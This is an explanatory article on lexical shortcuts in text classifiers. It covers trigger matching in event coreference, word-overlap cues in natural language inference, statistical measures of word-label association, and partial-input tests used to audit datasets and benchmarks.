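# Lexical shortcuts in text classifiers: detecting and reducing reliance on surface words

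## Lexical shortcuts, explained through event coreference

A text classifier is a program that assigns a label to a text or a pair of texts. Developers train it on examples that people have labelled, then score it on further examples. A classifier can score highly without learning the relation behind the labels. If certain words tend to occur with a certain label in the training data, a rule based on those words alone can produce much of the score. A lexical shortcut is a rule of this kind, which predicts the label in the training data from surface words rather than from the relation the task asks for.

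One football report says that a team "Defeated Denmark in the round of 16", and another says that a team "Defeated Spain in the round of 16". Both matches finished 1-1 and went to a penalty shootout, which ended 3-2 against Denmark and 4-3 against Spain. A reader can tell from the opponents' names that these are two matches. Ding, Min and colleagues (2024) trained a leading system, from *Focus on what matters* (Held, Iter and Jurafsky, 2021), on general news and ran it on football reports. In *A Rationale-centric Counterfactual Data Augmentation Method for Cross-Document Event Coreference Resolution*, they report that it treated the two matches as one. The same design got the pair right after they added edited texts to its training data.

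### Event coreference

The system's task was event coreference, deciding whether two mentions refer to the same real-world event. An event mention is a stretch of text that reports a particular event. Its trigger is the word or phrase that names the event, usually a verb or a noun. The trigger in both reports is "Defeated". The arguments are the participants, the time and the place, so Denmark is an argument of one mention and Spain of the other. *Generalizing Cross-Document Event Coreference Resolution Across Multiple Corpora* (Bugert, Reimers and Gurevych, 2020) uses a common definition, in which two mentions corefer if their actions, participants, times and places all agree in meaning.

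Wording can be a poor guide to meaning. In *Constrained Multi-Task Learning for Event Coreference Resolution*, Lu and Ng (2021) discuss a news item about two men accused of hacking a British soldier to death. Both are charged with murder, and one is also charged with the attempted murder of two police officers. "Hacking" and the first "murder" refer to the same event, although the words are unalike, while the two uses of "murder" refer to different events. A program that compared only the trigger words would get both pairs wrong.

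Comparing arguments is harder than comparing triggers, partly because arguments are often missing. Bugert and colleagues point out that a single sentence rarely names the action, participants, time and place together. A system may have to infer the missing details from the rest of the article, which sometimes does not contain them.

Three English collections of news articles recur in this research:

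- ECB+ (Event Coreference Bank Plus) has 982 articles on 43 topics, and each topic covers two similar events, such as a bank explosion in Oregon in 2008 and another in Athens in 2012.
- GVC (the Gun Violence Corpus) has 510 articles on 241 incidents, so words like "kill" and "wounded" keep coming back for different victims.
- FCC (the Football Coreference Corpus) has 451 articles on football tournaments, and most of its links join mentions of one event in articles about different matches.

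The usual score, CoNLL F1, runs from 0 to 100 and compares a system's groups of mentions with those made by annotators. It is the mean of three scores: MUC, which counts correct links; B-cubed, which is computed mention by mention; and CEAF-e, which matches whole groups.

Bugert and colleagues measured how well trigger matching works alone. Their simplest rule puts two mentions in the same group whenever their triggers share a lemma, the dictionary form of a word, so "defeated" and "defeats" match. A variant first sorts the articles into sets by content, then applies the rule within each set. The table compares both with Held and colleagues' system, using the scores that Ding and colleagues list for that system.

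| Method (CoNLL F1) | ECB+ | FCC | GVC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Same lemma, all articles together (Bugert and colleagues) | 61.9 | 42.9 | 33.8 |
| Same lemma, articles sorted first (Bugert and colleagues) | 74.4 | 42.9 | 50.3 |
| Trained system (Held and colleagues) | 85.7 | 64.4 | 83.7 |

The sorted rule comes within about eleven points of the trained system on ECB+ but falls more than thirty short on GVC. Its performance depends heavily on which articles are compared. In *Piecing Together Cross-Document Coreference Resolution Datasets*, Zhukova, Ruas and colleagues (2026) ran a same-lemma rule on FCC under a somewhat different scoring set-up, and it scored 64.7 within sets of related reports and 41.0 across the whole collection. When two reports cover the same match, the shared word "defeated" is a fairly safe sign that they mean the same event, but it is a poor sign across a tournament, where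 the word describes many different matches.

### How a pairwise scorer works

Most recent systems use a pairwise scorer, a classifier that takes two event mentions together and scores whether they refer to the same event. Ahmed, Nath and colleagues (2023) describe a typical one in *2*n is better than n^2*. It takes the sentence around each trigger (or the whole article, in a second version) and places markers before and after the trigger. It then joins the two passages into a single input for a transformer, a neural network that gives each word a vector (a list of numbers) that depends on both the word and the other words in the input.

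From the transformer's output the scorer keeps a summary vector *s* for the whole input and the vectors *a* and *b* for the two triggers. It also multiplies *a* and *b* entry by entry, written *a* ⊙ *b*, and lays the four vectors end to end:

*h* = [*s*, *a*, *b*, *a* ⊙ *b*]

A small classifier turns *h* into a score between 0 and 1. The score depends somewhat on the order of the passages, so Ahmed and colleagues run each pair in both orders and average the two scores. Training adjusts the transformer and the classifier together, pushing the score towards 1 for pairs that annotators marked as the same event and towards 0 for the others.

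The last step is clustering, which links two mentions if their score is above 0.5 and treats all mentions connected by a chain of links as one event. A single wrong link can therefore merge two large groups. Ahmed and colleagues found such errors in their own output, where the wrong link joined two near-identical mentions, one about a British hiker and one about a New Zealand hiker. Held and colleagues cluster more cautiously, working through the pairs from the highest score down and merging two groups only if the average score between them is above 0.5. Their *h* contains only the two trigger vectors and the product, with no summary vector.

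The product *a* ⊙ *b* makes it easy for the classifier to match triggers. Its entries add up to the dot product of *a* and *b*, a standard measure of how similar two vectors are. If *a* is (2, 1) and *b* is also (2, 1), the product is (4, 1) and the sum is 5; if *b* is (−1, 2), the product is (−2, 2) and the sum is 0. A classifier that puts the same positive weight on every entry of this block, and zero on the rest of *h*, therefore detects similar triggers. There is no corresponding block for participants or dates, so the difference between Denmark and Spain can affect the score only if the transformer has encoded it in *s*, *a* or *b*.

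The transformer can do that, since each of these vectors depends on the surrounding words. But it learns to do so only as far as this reduces the error on the training pairs, and the shortcut already works on those pairs much of the time. Ding and colleagues found that 70% of the coreferent training pairs they drew from ECB+ have triggers with similar spelling, while the triggers of non-coreferent pairs typically differ. Yao, Yang and colleagues (2025) use the same four-part vector in *Argument-Centric Causal Intervention Method for Mitigating Bias in Cross-Document Event Coreference Resolution*, and they also attribute scorers' greater reliance on triggers than on arguments to this imbalance.

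The choice of training pairs can affect how likely a scorer is to rely on surface words. Only 5 to 10% of all possible pairs corefer, and most of the rest look nothing alike, so a scorer trained on a random sample gets most of its negative examples right by detecting different words. Ahmed and colleagues instead keep only pairs that a lemma-based filter classifies as coreferent, which have matching or associated triggers and overlapping sentences. Among these, similar wording no longer separates the pairs that corefer from those that do not. The filter alone scores 76.4 on ECB+ and 51.8 on GVC, and adding the sentence-level scorer raises these scores to 80.3 and 73.7. The 22-point gain on GVC is hard to explain if the scorer only matches triggers. The drawback is that the filter discards coreferent pairs with dissimilar wording, which might include "hacking" and "murder", and the scorer cannot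 recover them.

### The same problem in natural language inference

A shortcut similar to trigger matching appears in a different task, natural language inference (NLI). An NLI classifier takes two sentences, a premise and a hypothesis, and decides whether the premise entails the hypothesis, contradicts it or does neither. For example, the premise "The judge was paid by the actor" entails the hypothesis "The actor paid the judge". A crude rule that predicts entailment whenever every word of the hypothesis occurs in the premise gets this example right. But the rule also predicts entailment for the hypothesis "The judge paid the actor", which the premise does not entail.

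McCoy, Pavlick and Linzen (2019), in *Right for the Wrong Reasons*, built a test set called HANS around this word-overlap rule and two narrower versions of it. They generated 30,000 sentence pairs from templates. The rule gives the right answer for half of them. The other half is a challenge set, meaning test examples built so that the shortcut gives the wrong answer. One of the models they tested was BERT, then among the best available, which had been trained on MNLI, a standard NLI dataset. BERT scored 84% on MNLI's own test set. On the HANS pairs for plain word overlap, it scored 95% where entailment was the correct answer and 16% where it was not. Guessing would score 50%. BERT scored 0% on pairs where the only change was that the subject and object were swapped.

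People could judge most of the examples correctly. Three linguists averaged 97%, and crowd workers averaged 76% without strongly favouring either answer. McCoy and colleagues mainly blamed the training data. MNLI had 2,158 training examples that supported the overlap rule and 261 that contradicted it. In 133 of those 261, the premise contained a negation that the hypothesis lacked, so a model could handle them with one more rule about words. When they added 30,000 HANS-like examples to the training data, BERT's score on HANS rose to nearly 100%.

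It is less clear how much of that was general learning. On a separate set of sentences with comparisons, the extra training raised BERT's score from 28% to 73% on short sentences but only from 26% to 33% on long ones, again counting only pairs where entailment was the wrong answer. These scores are dated, since much stronger models have replaced BERT.

### Predictive cues, cues in use and illegitimate cues

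People who call something a shortcut may be making any of three claims, and evidence for one is often poor evidence for another. One cue that might be called a shortcut is "both mentions have the same trigger".

The claim that the cue predicts the label is about a dataset, and anyone can check it by counting, without a trained model. The lemma rule's score of 74.4 on ECB+ is one such check.

A model's reliance on a cue is how much its output depends on that cue. Bugert and colleagues could examine this directly because their system used decision trees, whose input features can be ranked by how much each one improved the trees' decisions. In the ECB+ model, the top feature was whether the triggers had the same lemma, and the other leading features also compared triggers or general wording. In the GVC model, lemma identity came fifth, behind the gap between the articles' publication dates.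 A ranking for decision trees is weak evidence about a transformer, though, and a cue can predict the label without the model using it. In HANS, for example, the answer depends on who did what to whom. Earlier tests suggested that BERT could tell subjects from objects, but the BERT classifier trained for NLI failed on examples that required this distinction.

By this standard, the Denmark and Spain pair is weaker evidence than it looks. The two passages share the trigger, but they also share the round, the shootout and the 1-1 draw, any of which could have raised the score. Ding and colleagues have a cleaner case, a coreferent pair that the same system had wrongly judged not coreferent. Changing one trigger to match the other, and nothing else, shifted the score considerably.

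Whether a model should use the cue depends on the task and cannot be determined by counting how often the cue appears with each label. In *Informativeness and Invariance*, Eisenstein (2022) uses a toy grammar to show that a feature can correlate with the label even though changing the feature would not change the label. A label can also depend on a fethat does not correlate with it. Almost every feature of a text correlates with the label to some degree, so Eisenstein concludes that identifying the harmful correlations requires domain knowledge. *Are All Spurious Features in Natural Language Alike?* (2022) adds that many features considered spurious do matter to the label but do not determine it on their own.

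A shared trigger seems to be a feature of this sort. Ding and colleagues call trigger matching a spurious pattern, but their list of what decides coreference includes the action, which is what the trigger names. Replacing "defeated" with "congratulated" changes the event, while replacing it with "beat" does not. The mistake is letting a trigger match decide coreference when the arguments differ. A scorer that ignored triggers could instead merge Denmark's defeat with the goal Denmark scored earlier in the same match, since the teams, date and stadium are all the same.

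## What word counts in the training data show

Four counts are enough to work out how well a trigger match predicts coreference. Suppose a training set has 1,000 pairs of event mentions, of which 200 corefer. The triggers match in 140 of those 200 pairs and in 80 of the other 800. The 140 is based on the 70% that Ding and colleagues found in ECB+, and the other numbers are invented.

| | Same event | Different events | Total |
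|---|---|---|---|
| Triggers match | 140 | 80 | 220 |
| Triggers differ | 60 | 720 | 780 |
| Total | 200 | 800 | 1,000 |

Pairs corefer 64% of the time (140 of 220) when their triggers match and 8% of the time (60 of 780) when they don't. A classifier that used only the trigger match would get 860 of the 1,000 pairs right, while one that always answered "different events" would get 800.

### Measuring an association

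The odds ratio divides the odds of a match among coreferent pairs by the odds of a match among the rest:

odds ratio = (140 / 60) ÷ (80 / 720) = 21

An odds ratio of 1 would mean that matches are equally common in both groups. The ratio would be exactly 1 if 560 of the 800 other pairs (also 70%) had matching triggers, so the 70% is not evidence of an association by itself.

The odds ratio suits event coreference because developers choose how many non-coreferent pairs to train on. With ten times as many non-coreferent pairs and the same match rate among them, only 15% of matching pairs would be coreferent, but the odds ratio would still be 21.

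Pointwise mutual information (PMI) compares how common a label is when the cue is present with how common it is overall:

PMI = log [ *p*(label | cue) / *p*(label) ]

In the example this is log₂(0.64 / 0.20), or about 1.7. PMI takes no account of how often a cue occurs. A word that appears once in a whole dataset gets the highest possible PMI for whatever label it happened to have. Gardner, Merrill and colleagues (2021), in *Competency Problems*, point out that researchers had dealt with this by adding arbitrary frequency cut-offs. They propose a standard test statistic instead:

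*z* = (*p̂* − *p*₀) / √( *p*₀(1 − *p*₀) / *n* )

Here *n* is the number of times the word occurs, *p̂* is the share of those occurrences that have the label, and *p*₀ is the share expected if the word carried no information. For SNLI, an NLI dataset with three equally common labels, *p*₀ is 1/3. A word that occurs once, in a contradiction, has a *z* of 1.4. A word that occurs 10,000 times, 40% of them in contradictions, has a *z* of 14, although PMI would rank it far below the word that occurs once. In the coreference example, *p*₀ should be 0.2, the overall share of coreferent pairs, which gives a *z* of about 16. This value overstates the certainty somewhat, because the formula treats the pairs as independent and one mention can appear in many of them.

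Gardner and colleagues computed *z* for all 28,000 or so words in SNLI. They set a strict threshold (a *z* of roughly 5) to allow for the number of tests, and many more words passed it than a PMI ranking would suggest. Some were giveaways that earlier studies had found, such as "nobody" for contradiction. Others were words that few people would think to look for. "For" and "to" had the highest *z* for the neutral label, and "there" had the highest for entailment.

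They also offer a simple model of how such associations arise. Suppose a word is equally likely to appear with a positive or a negative label, but the person writing the examples discards a fraction *r* of the negative ones. The share of positive labels among the remaining examples is then 1 / (2 − *r*). If *r* is 0.2, this is 56% rather than 50%. With 100 occurrences of the word, *z* is 1.1, too small to distinguish from chance, but with 10,000 it is 11. Collecting more data in the same way does not change the bias, but makes it easier to detect and presumably easier to learn.

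### How far matching gets on ECB+

The real 70% comes from about 14,300 training pairs, which Ding and colleagues formed by pairing each mention with its five nearest neighbours in a trained vector space. They compared the root forms of the two triggers by edit distance, the number of single-character changes needed to turn one string into the other. They counted triggers as similar if they scored at least 80 out of 100 on a scale derived from this distance, so "defeated" and "beat" would count as different.

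Ding and colleagues also list a score of 76.5 CoNLL F1 on ECB+, credited to Barhom and colleagues, for a rule that only matches the lemmas of the triggers' head words. That is slightly above Bugert and colleagues' best same-lemma score and about nine points below Held and colleagues' trained system. The rule also beat GPT-4, which scored 70.0 when Ding and colleagues prompted it without task-specific training, though far stronger models have since replaced GPT-4.

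### Why training picks up these cues

Training adjusts a model in small steps that reduce its error. In the invented data, a scorer that has learned to match triggers already gets 860 pairs right, and only the other 140 still push it towards a different rule. *On a Benefit of Mask Language Modeling* (2021) shows this effect on a small scale. One input feature agreed with the label in all but a fraction *ν* of the examples, while the full input determined the label completely. Simple networks tended to get stuck for a while at an accuracy of 1 − *ν*, the same accuracy as using that one feature alone.

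How strongly a model relies on a cue seems to depend on how easy the cue is to extract from the input, compared with the feature the task calls for, and on how many training examples contradict it. Jha, Lovering and Pavlick (2020) varied both factors in *Does Data Augmentation Improve Generalization in NLP?* Their inputs were sequences of ten numbers. The shortcut was always whether the number 2 appeared. The intended feature, which determined the label, ranged from easy (the number 1 appears somewhere) to hard (two neighbouring numbers are equal). In the 200,000 starting examples, the shortcut and the intended feature were either both present or both absent, so they predicted the label equally well.

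They then added two kinds of counterexample. Some had the shortcut without the intended feature, like a coreference pair with the same trigger but different events. Others had the intended feature without the shortcut, like "hacking" and "murder" used as triggers for the same event. When the intended feature was easy, the network learned it even with only one shortcut-only example for every 10,000 with both features. When it was hard, a one-to-one ratio was generally not enough. The network stopped using the shortcut, the 2, but mostly failed to learn the intended feature.

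The kind of counterexample mattered too. Across all the runs, adding examples with the shortcut alone raised accuracy on test cases of the same kind but had no detectable effect on cases with the intended feature alone. When Jha and colleagues added a small number of examples with the intended feature alone, up to about 2,000, the errors looked as if the network had replaced "no 2, so the label is 0" with "no 2, so the label is 1", which is still a rule about the number 2. Similarly, adding a few pairs like "hacking" and "murder" might make a scorer more lenient about triggers that differ without making it more sensitive to arguments.

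These were small networks trained from scratch on artificial data. Lovering, Jha and colleagues (2021), in *Predicting Inductive Biases of Pre-Trained Models*, moved on to language models such as BERT, which start with a good deal of knowledge about language. The models had to tell grammatical sentences from ungrammatical ones, with 20 pairings of a grammatical rule and a shortcut. In one pairing, the rule was that "ever" needs a negation in the right position, and the shortcut was the presence of a negation anywhere in the sentence. "The student who was not wrong ever resigned" has a negation but breaks the rule.

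Lovering and colleagues measured how easy a feature was to extract by its minimum description length, the number of bits needed to transmit the feature's values to someone who already has the model's representations. A feature that a classifier learns quickly needs few bits. They divided the shortcut's description length by the rule's, so a high ratio means the rule is relatively easy to extract. The rank correlation between this ratio and the average test score was 0.79 for BERT, 0.83 for RoBERTa, 0.73 for GPT-2 and 0.57 for T5. It was only 0.14 for an older network that started from fixed word vectors, which needed many counterexamples whatever the ratio. They note that they have not shown the relationship to be causal.

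*On the Foundations of Shortcut Learning* (2023) cites earlier experiments by Hermann and Lampinen in which image models sometimes relied on the less predictive of two features because its relation to the label was simpler. Counting how often each feature occurred with each label would have ranked the other feature higher.

Hagen, Deckers and colleagues (2025), in *Investigating Counterclaims in Causality Extraction from Text*, varied the number of counterexamples in real news text. The task was to detect sentences that state a causal link. Existing datasets had little coverage of sentences that deny one, such as "Not a single person was left stranded by the strike", so the researchers rewrote about half of the causal sentences in one corpus as denials. A RoBERTa model trained on the original corpus classified 50 of 105 denials as causal, while one trained on the new version classified 3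 as causal. The counterexamples may not explain all of this improvement, because the new version also gave denials their own label. Rewriting by hand may also have introduced new cues, such as "despite", which is an easy way to turn a causal sentence into a denial.

Trigger matching fits this account because the pairwise scorer's product *a* ⊙ *b* makes a match easy to extract, and because few pairs in the invented data (140 in 1,000) contradict the shortcut.

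### The dispute over "spurious"

Gardner and colleagues take the strictest position, that in a language-understanding task every correlation between a single word and a label is spurious. They call a task a competency problem if no single feature gives any information about the label by itself. Their example is "amazing" in film reviews. The word usually goes with praise, but it can also follow "not" or be sarcastic, so a competent reader would not judge a review by that word alone. They accept that the correlation is useful for sorting reviews, but they object to treating a score obtained this way as a measure of understanding.

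Eisenstein replies that this treats quite different cases alike. In "the pizza was amazing", both "pizza" and "amazing" might correlate with positive labels because the reviewers like pizza. Replacing "pizza" with "movie" keeps the sentence positive, but replacing "amazing" with "greasy" does not. It is also easy to imagine reviewers who dislike pizza but hard to imagine any who use "amazing" as a complaint, so the "pizza" correlation is much more likely to fail on new data.

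Eisenstein also shows that, in his toy grammar, words like "amazing" would carry no information about the label only if negative reviews contained negated praise ("wasn't delicious") exactly as often as positive reviews contained plain praise. Reviewers who use negated praise less often than that are not biased in any ordinary sense. He still finds the counts useful, since the correlations most worth removing are those where changing the word would not change the label.

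Schwartz and Stanovsky (2022), in *On the Limitations of Dataset Balancing*, question the remedy of adding or removing examples until the correlations disappear. A training set could label "very good" and "not bad" as positive, and "very bad" and "not good" as negative. Every word occurs once with each label, so the set passes Gardner and colleagues' test. A model can still memorise the four phrases, and it will then get "not very good" wrong because it has learned that "very good" is positive. Balancing the two-word phrases as well would only move the problem to longer ones. If the balancing covered every combination up to the length of the longest text, a model would have nothing left to learn from the data.

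Schwartz and Stanovsky also argue that readers need defaults. Someone who asks who the president of the United States is, without naming a year, wants the current one, even though the answer for 2019 would be different. Balancing the data until no answer was more likely than another would remove such defaults. They would rather give models more context and train them to abstain or ask when they don't have enough.

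Schwartz and Stanovsky also describe an arms race between datasets and models. HellaSWAG, a test of common sense, excludes examples that an existing model found easy. The best score on it still rose from an initial 47% to 93% within a year or two. They suspect that larger models find subtler correlations, though the rise could also come partly from real improvement at the task.

A matching trigger is more like "amazing" than like "pizza", because changing the trigger can change which event the sentence reports. To make matches uninformative in the invented data, 560 of the 800 non-coreferent pairs would need matching triggers, instead of 80. Articles often leave out the participants or the date, and a scorer trained on such pairs would then have little evidence to use. *Are All Spurious Features in Natural Language Alike?* argues against making the label independent of a feature of this kind,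 and against requiring the label to stay the same whenever the feature changes, though both are usual requirements.

Of the 220 training pairs with matching triggers, 140 are coreferent and 80 are not. A more useful question is what distinguishes the two groups. If their arguments do, and there are enough such pairs, a scorer can learn to use a trigger match as evidence of coreference without treating it as proof.

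### A fake-news corpus with many cues

In other datasets, the predictive words are not valid evidence for the label. Verma (2026) audited a widely used fake-news detection corpus in *What Does 99% Accuracy Measure?*. The corpus combines 21,417 real articles, all from Reuters, with 23,481 articles from outlets that fact-checkers had flagged. Classifiers trained on it routinely score above 0.98 on F1, which runs from 0 to 1 and here combines the share of "fake" verdicts that are correct with the share of fake articles found.

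Verma found three leaks in the corpus. Its subject field has values that never overlap between real and fake articles, so a classifier given only this field scored a perfect 1.000. The tag "(Reuters)" appears in 99.21% of the real articles and 0.04% of the fake ones, an odds ratio of roughly 300,000. Under the usual random split, 19% of the test articles were exact copies of training articles. Verma then trained the same simple word-based classifier on the text alone, removing more of it each time.

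| What the classifier was trained on | F1 |
|---|---|
| Titles and articles as distributed | 0.9935 |
| Agency name removed | 0.9886 |
| Duplicates removed | 0.9865 |
| Agency name and duplicates removed | 0.9814 |
| The same, without the 100 most heavily weighted words | 0.9600 |
| The same, without the 1,000 most heavily weighted words | 0.9263 |

After the agency name and the duplicates were removed, a classifier trained on only 543 articles scored 0.9334. No short list of words explains results like these, because the two groups of articles differ in house style throughout. "Said" and the names of weekdays point to Reuters, while "video" and "getty", from picture credits, point to the other outlets.

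That style helped much less on new subjects. When Verma trained on some subjects and tested on others, the F1 of the best word-based classifier fell from 0.9905 to 0.8067. Much of the drop came from a change in the share of fake articles in the test set, from 46% to 12%. With the original share restored, the score was 0.9427. DistilBERT, a small transformer, scored higher than the word-based classifier on the random split (0.9993) but much lower on new subjects (0.6886 with the original share restored).

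Verma also tried the classifiers on LIAR, a collection of short political statements that fact-checkers had rated. None was as accurate as always answering "real", which is right 56% of the time. LIAR's statements average 18 words, while the news articles average 415, so the difference in length may explain some of that failure.

### From the data to the model

Word counts are the same whichever model someone trains on the data, so they cannot show how much a particular model relies on a word. The agency name has a very large odds ratio, yet removing it lowered the classifier's score by only half a point, because many other cues could take its place. Even that result does not show how much the original classifier relied on the name, since Verma trained a new one after each removal. Similarly, an odds ratio of 21 for matching triggers would not show whether a particular scorer also uses the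 arguments.

Gardner and colleagues also tested trained NLI models. For each label, they picked the 50 words with the highest *z* and the 50 with the lowest, and gave a model each word as its only input. In a model trained on SNLI, the average probability of a label was 8 to 15 percentage points higher for its high-*z* words than for its low-*z* words. In a model trained on RTE, which has about a hundredth as much data, the difference for entailment was 2 points. They caution that a word may affect a model differently inside a sentence. *UNMASK* (2026), a method for finding shortcuts in text classifiers, also tests whether a model relies on the cues associated with a label, and drops those the model does not appear to use.

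## What classifiers can do with part of the input

Gardner and colleagues checked trained models by using single words as the whole input. In partial-input tests, researchers more often keep a larger piece of each example, such as one sentence of a pair, and remove the rest. If a person could not work out the label from what remains, a classifier that still scores well is probably using a shortcut.

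Some researchers train a new classifier on the reduced examples, a procedure described in *Misleading Failures of Partial-input Baselines* (Feng, Wallace and Boyd-Graber, 2019). They choose which part of the input to keep, remove the rest from every training and test example, train a model from scratch, and test it on the reduced test set. The score shows how well the remaining part predicts the label in that dataset. It must be compared with a baseline, usually the majority baseline, which is the score for always giving the most common label.

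Other researchers run an already trained model on reduced examples without retraining it. The score depends on what that model learned and on how it handles input unlike anything in its training data, so a low score can be hard to interpret.

Prompting a model with part of the input and training it on that part can give very different results. Chandak, Goel and colleagues (2025), in *Answer Matching Outperforms Multiple Choice for Language Model Evaluation*, gave Qwen3-4B, a small language model, the answer options from multiple-choice tests without the questions. On MMLU-Pro, where guessing among the ten options would score 10%, the model scored 23% when prompted and 41% after training on the options alone. Their trained classifier scored 93% on GoldenSwag, a cleaned-up subset of HellaSWAG, compared with 87% on HellaSWAG itself. Without the context, prompted models do worse on GoldenSwag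 than on HellaSWAG, so prompting alone would have suggested that the cleaning had worked.

### Judging a hypothesis without its premise

Two papers from 2018 applied the test to NLI. A hypothesis such as "The actor paid the judge" has no correct label without a premise, so a classifier that reads only hypotheses should do no better than the majority baseline. Poliak, Naradowsky and colleagues (2018), in *Hypothesis Only Baselines in Natural Language Inference*, trained such a classifier on each of ten datasets. The table gives its accuracy in per cent.

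| Dataset | Sentence pairs | Hypothesis only | Majority baseline |
|---|---|---|---|
| SNLI | 550,000 | 69.0 | 34.3 |
| MNLI (development set) | 425,000 | 55.5 | 35.5 |
| SPR | 150,000 | 86.6 | 65.4 |
| FN+ | 150,000 | 61.1 | 57.5 |
| JOCI | 30,000 | 62.6 | 57.3 |
| SciTail | 25,000 | 66.6 | 60.0 |
| SICK | 10,000 | 56.9 | 56.9 |
| MPE | 10,000 | 42.4 | 42.4 |
| ADD-1 | 5,000 | 85.3 | 85.3 |
| DPR | 3,400 | 50.0 | 50.0 |

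The classifier beat the baseline on six datasets, including SPR, where it also beat the best published score (80.6%) for a system that read both sentences. On the other four datasets it matched the baseline exactly, because it gave every example the same label.

Those four are also the four smallest datasets, so the classifier may simply have had too little data to learn from. DPR is a clear example because its hypotheses repeat the whole premise with a noun in place of a pronoun, as in "People raise dogs because dogs are afraid of thieves". A person could often judge such a sentence without seeing the premise, so the classifier failed to use information that the hypothesis contained.

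Gururangan, Swayamdipta and colleagues (2018), in *Annotation Artifacts in Natural Language Inference Data*, got similar results with a much simpler classifier that uses only words and pairs of adjacent words. It scored 67.0% on SNLI and 53.9% on MNLI. They traced the cues to the way crowd workers wrote the hypotheses. Each worker saw a premise and had to write one sentence that it entailed, one that it contradicted and one that it left open. An easy way to write an entailed sentence is to replace a word with a more general one, such as "dog" with "animal". Adding a purpose or a reason leaves the question open, and adding "nobody" or "no" usually contradicts the premise. The instructions may have encouraged some of this, because they gave "There are animals outdoors" as an example of an entailed sentence, and "animal" and "outdoors" were both among the five words most associated with entailment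 in SNLI.

Gururangan and colleagues then labelled test examples easy if their hypothesis-only classifier got them right and hard if it got them wrong. The best full-input model they tried scored 93.4% on the easy SNLI examples and 72.7% on the hard ones. They concluded that such models rely heavily on cues in the hypothesis. The gap fits that conclusion, but the hard examples may be harder for other reasons too. The full-input model must also have learned a good deal more than those cues, because a model that used only the same cues as the hypothesis-only classifier, in the same way, would have scored close to zero on the hard examples.

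### Choosing a warrant by the word "not"

*Probing Neural Network Comprehension of Natural Language Arguments* (Niven and Kao, 2019) used partial inputs to help explain a surprisingly good result. The task gives the model a claim and a reason, and the model has to choose the warrant, which is the statement that connects them. In one example, the claim is that Google is not a harmful monopoly, and the reason is that people can choose not to use Google. The right warrant is "Other search engines don't redirect to Google", and the wrong one is "All other search engines redirect to Google".

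BERT's best accuracy over 20 training runs was 77%, only three points below the average for people without training in the task. When Niven and Kao trained it on the two warrants alone, with no claim or reason, its best run still reached 71%, compared with 50% for guessing. The strongest single cue they found was "not". In 64% of the examples, just one of the two warrants contained it, and that warrant was the right one in 61% of those examples.

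"Probing Neural Network Comprehension of Natural Language Arguments" argues that statistical cues in the dataset account for all of BERT's performance. Part of the argument is that BERT's best score was 71% with the warrants alone, and that adding the reason raised it by four points and adding the claim raised it by two, which together make up the difference from the 77% it reached with the full input. This is not very convincing, because the figures are the best runs of separately trained models. The median score fell from 67.5% with the warrants alone to 57.4% when the reason was added.

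Their other test is much stronger. Negating the claim makes the other warrant the right one, so Niven and Kao added a copy of every test example with the claim negated. Each warrant was then right once and wrong once. Any classifier that chooses by the warrants alone picks the same warrant in both copies and gets exactly half of them right. BERT, trained on the original data, averaged 50% and never exceeded 53%.

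### Separating triggers from arguments

In event coreference, the input divides naturally into the triggers and everything else. This gives four versions of each pair, shown here with the two football reports.

- **Full input:** "Defeated Denmark in the round of 16" and "Defeated Spain in the round of 16".
- **Trigger-only input:** "Defeated" and "Defeated".
- **Argument-only input:** "___ Denmark in the round of 16" and "___ Spain in the round of 16".
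- **Neither:** blanks in place of all the words.

The version with neither part checks the test itself. A classifier trained on it should do no better than always answering "different events". If it does better, something else in the input, such as the length of the passages, predicts the label. The subject field in Verma's fake-news corpus leaked the label in this way.

If that check finds no problems and a classifier trained on the full input does well, the scores of classifiers trained on each part alone could follow several patterns.

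| Trigger-only score | Argument-only score | Likely meaning |
|---|---|---|
| Close to full | Close to baseline | Triggers predict most labels, so a full-input model could ignore the arguments |
| Close to baseline | Close to full | Arguments predict most labels, or the context gives the triggers away |
| Close to full | Close to full | The two parts carry much the same information, and a full-input model could use either |
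| In between | In between | Each part has some information that the other lacks |
| Close to baseline | Close to baseline | The label depends on the combination, or the classifiers failed to learn |

In the invented set of 1,000 pairs, the baseline is 80% and a rule that only matches triggers scores 86%. A trained trigger-only classifier could do better than the rule, because it could also learn that "hacking" and "murder" often go together. But the baseline is only 20 points below a perfect score, so differences of a few points matter.

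The argument-only score needs the most careful interpretation, because the words around a blank can reveal what belongs in it. Anyone who reads Lu and Ng's example as "charged with the attempted ___ of two police officers" will think of "murder". Many language models will predict the same word, since BERT and similar models were trained to fill in blanks. An argument-only classifier could therefore infer both triggers and then match them. One check would be to measure how often a language model correctly predicts the missing triggers.

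Bugert and colleagues ran a test like this on their trained system, replacing the words for one component at a time in the test articles. On ECB+, hiding the actions hurt performance the most, which agrees with the high ranking of trigger features in that model. On the football corpus, hiding components made the system merge even more mentions that it should have kept apart. They warn that their masking was incomplete because annotators had marked only the main word of each action and participant and, in the football and gun-violence corpora, only some of the events. An article could therefore still mention the hidden event in other words.

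Some event models also have trigger-only or argument-only branches built into them, but those are there to change how the model learns.

### Language models without the passage

People who build tests for large language models now use partial inputs to decide which questions to keep. In *METER*, Li, Huang and colleagues (2026) wanted questions about cause and effect that a model could answer only by reading a passage. They started from pairs of events that annotators had marked as cause and effect. They showed each pair, without its passage, to Gemini 2.5 Pro, GPT-5 and a large Qwen3 model, and kept it only if all three classified it as having no inherent causal link. This filter, a minimum length and a review by three people together removed over 90% of the pairs and left 6,372.

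The filter applies only to the pairs of events. Gemini 2.5 Pro wrote the incorrect answer options afterwards, so the filter could not remove any giveaways in their wording. Human editors revised the options, but they may not have noticed a pattern that only shows up over thousands of questions.

A filter can also fail against a better model. *Gated Against One Model, Open to the Next* (Ovcharov, 2026) filtered 11,990 four-option questions from an examination for Ukrainian judges. Ovcharov gave Claude Haiku 4.5 each set of options in eight random orders, without the question, and dropped the items it got right five or more times. On the remaining 8,128, Haiku scored 20%, below the 25% expected from guessing. GPT-5.6, which was not used in the filtering, scored 52% on the same items, also without the questions. Li and colleagues' three models probably make a stricter filter than Haiku alone,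 but a stronger model might still answer correctly without the passage.

Some above-chance scores come from a model favoring one answer letter. Llama 3.1 8B scored 29% on Ovcharov's filtered items, but it answered A to 92% of them, and A was the right answer slightly more often than the other letters. Ovcharov corrected for this bias by placing the right answer in each position in turn. GPT-5.6 still scored about 27 points above chance after the correction.

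Recent models also do well on older reading tests without the passage. *Your Benchmark Is Not Saturated* (2026) includes results for RACE, a reading-comprehension test with four options per question. Gemini 3.8 Flash scored 96% with the passage and 67% without it. The much weaker Qwen2.5-7B scored 90% and 53%.

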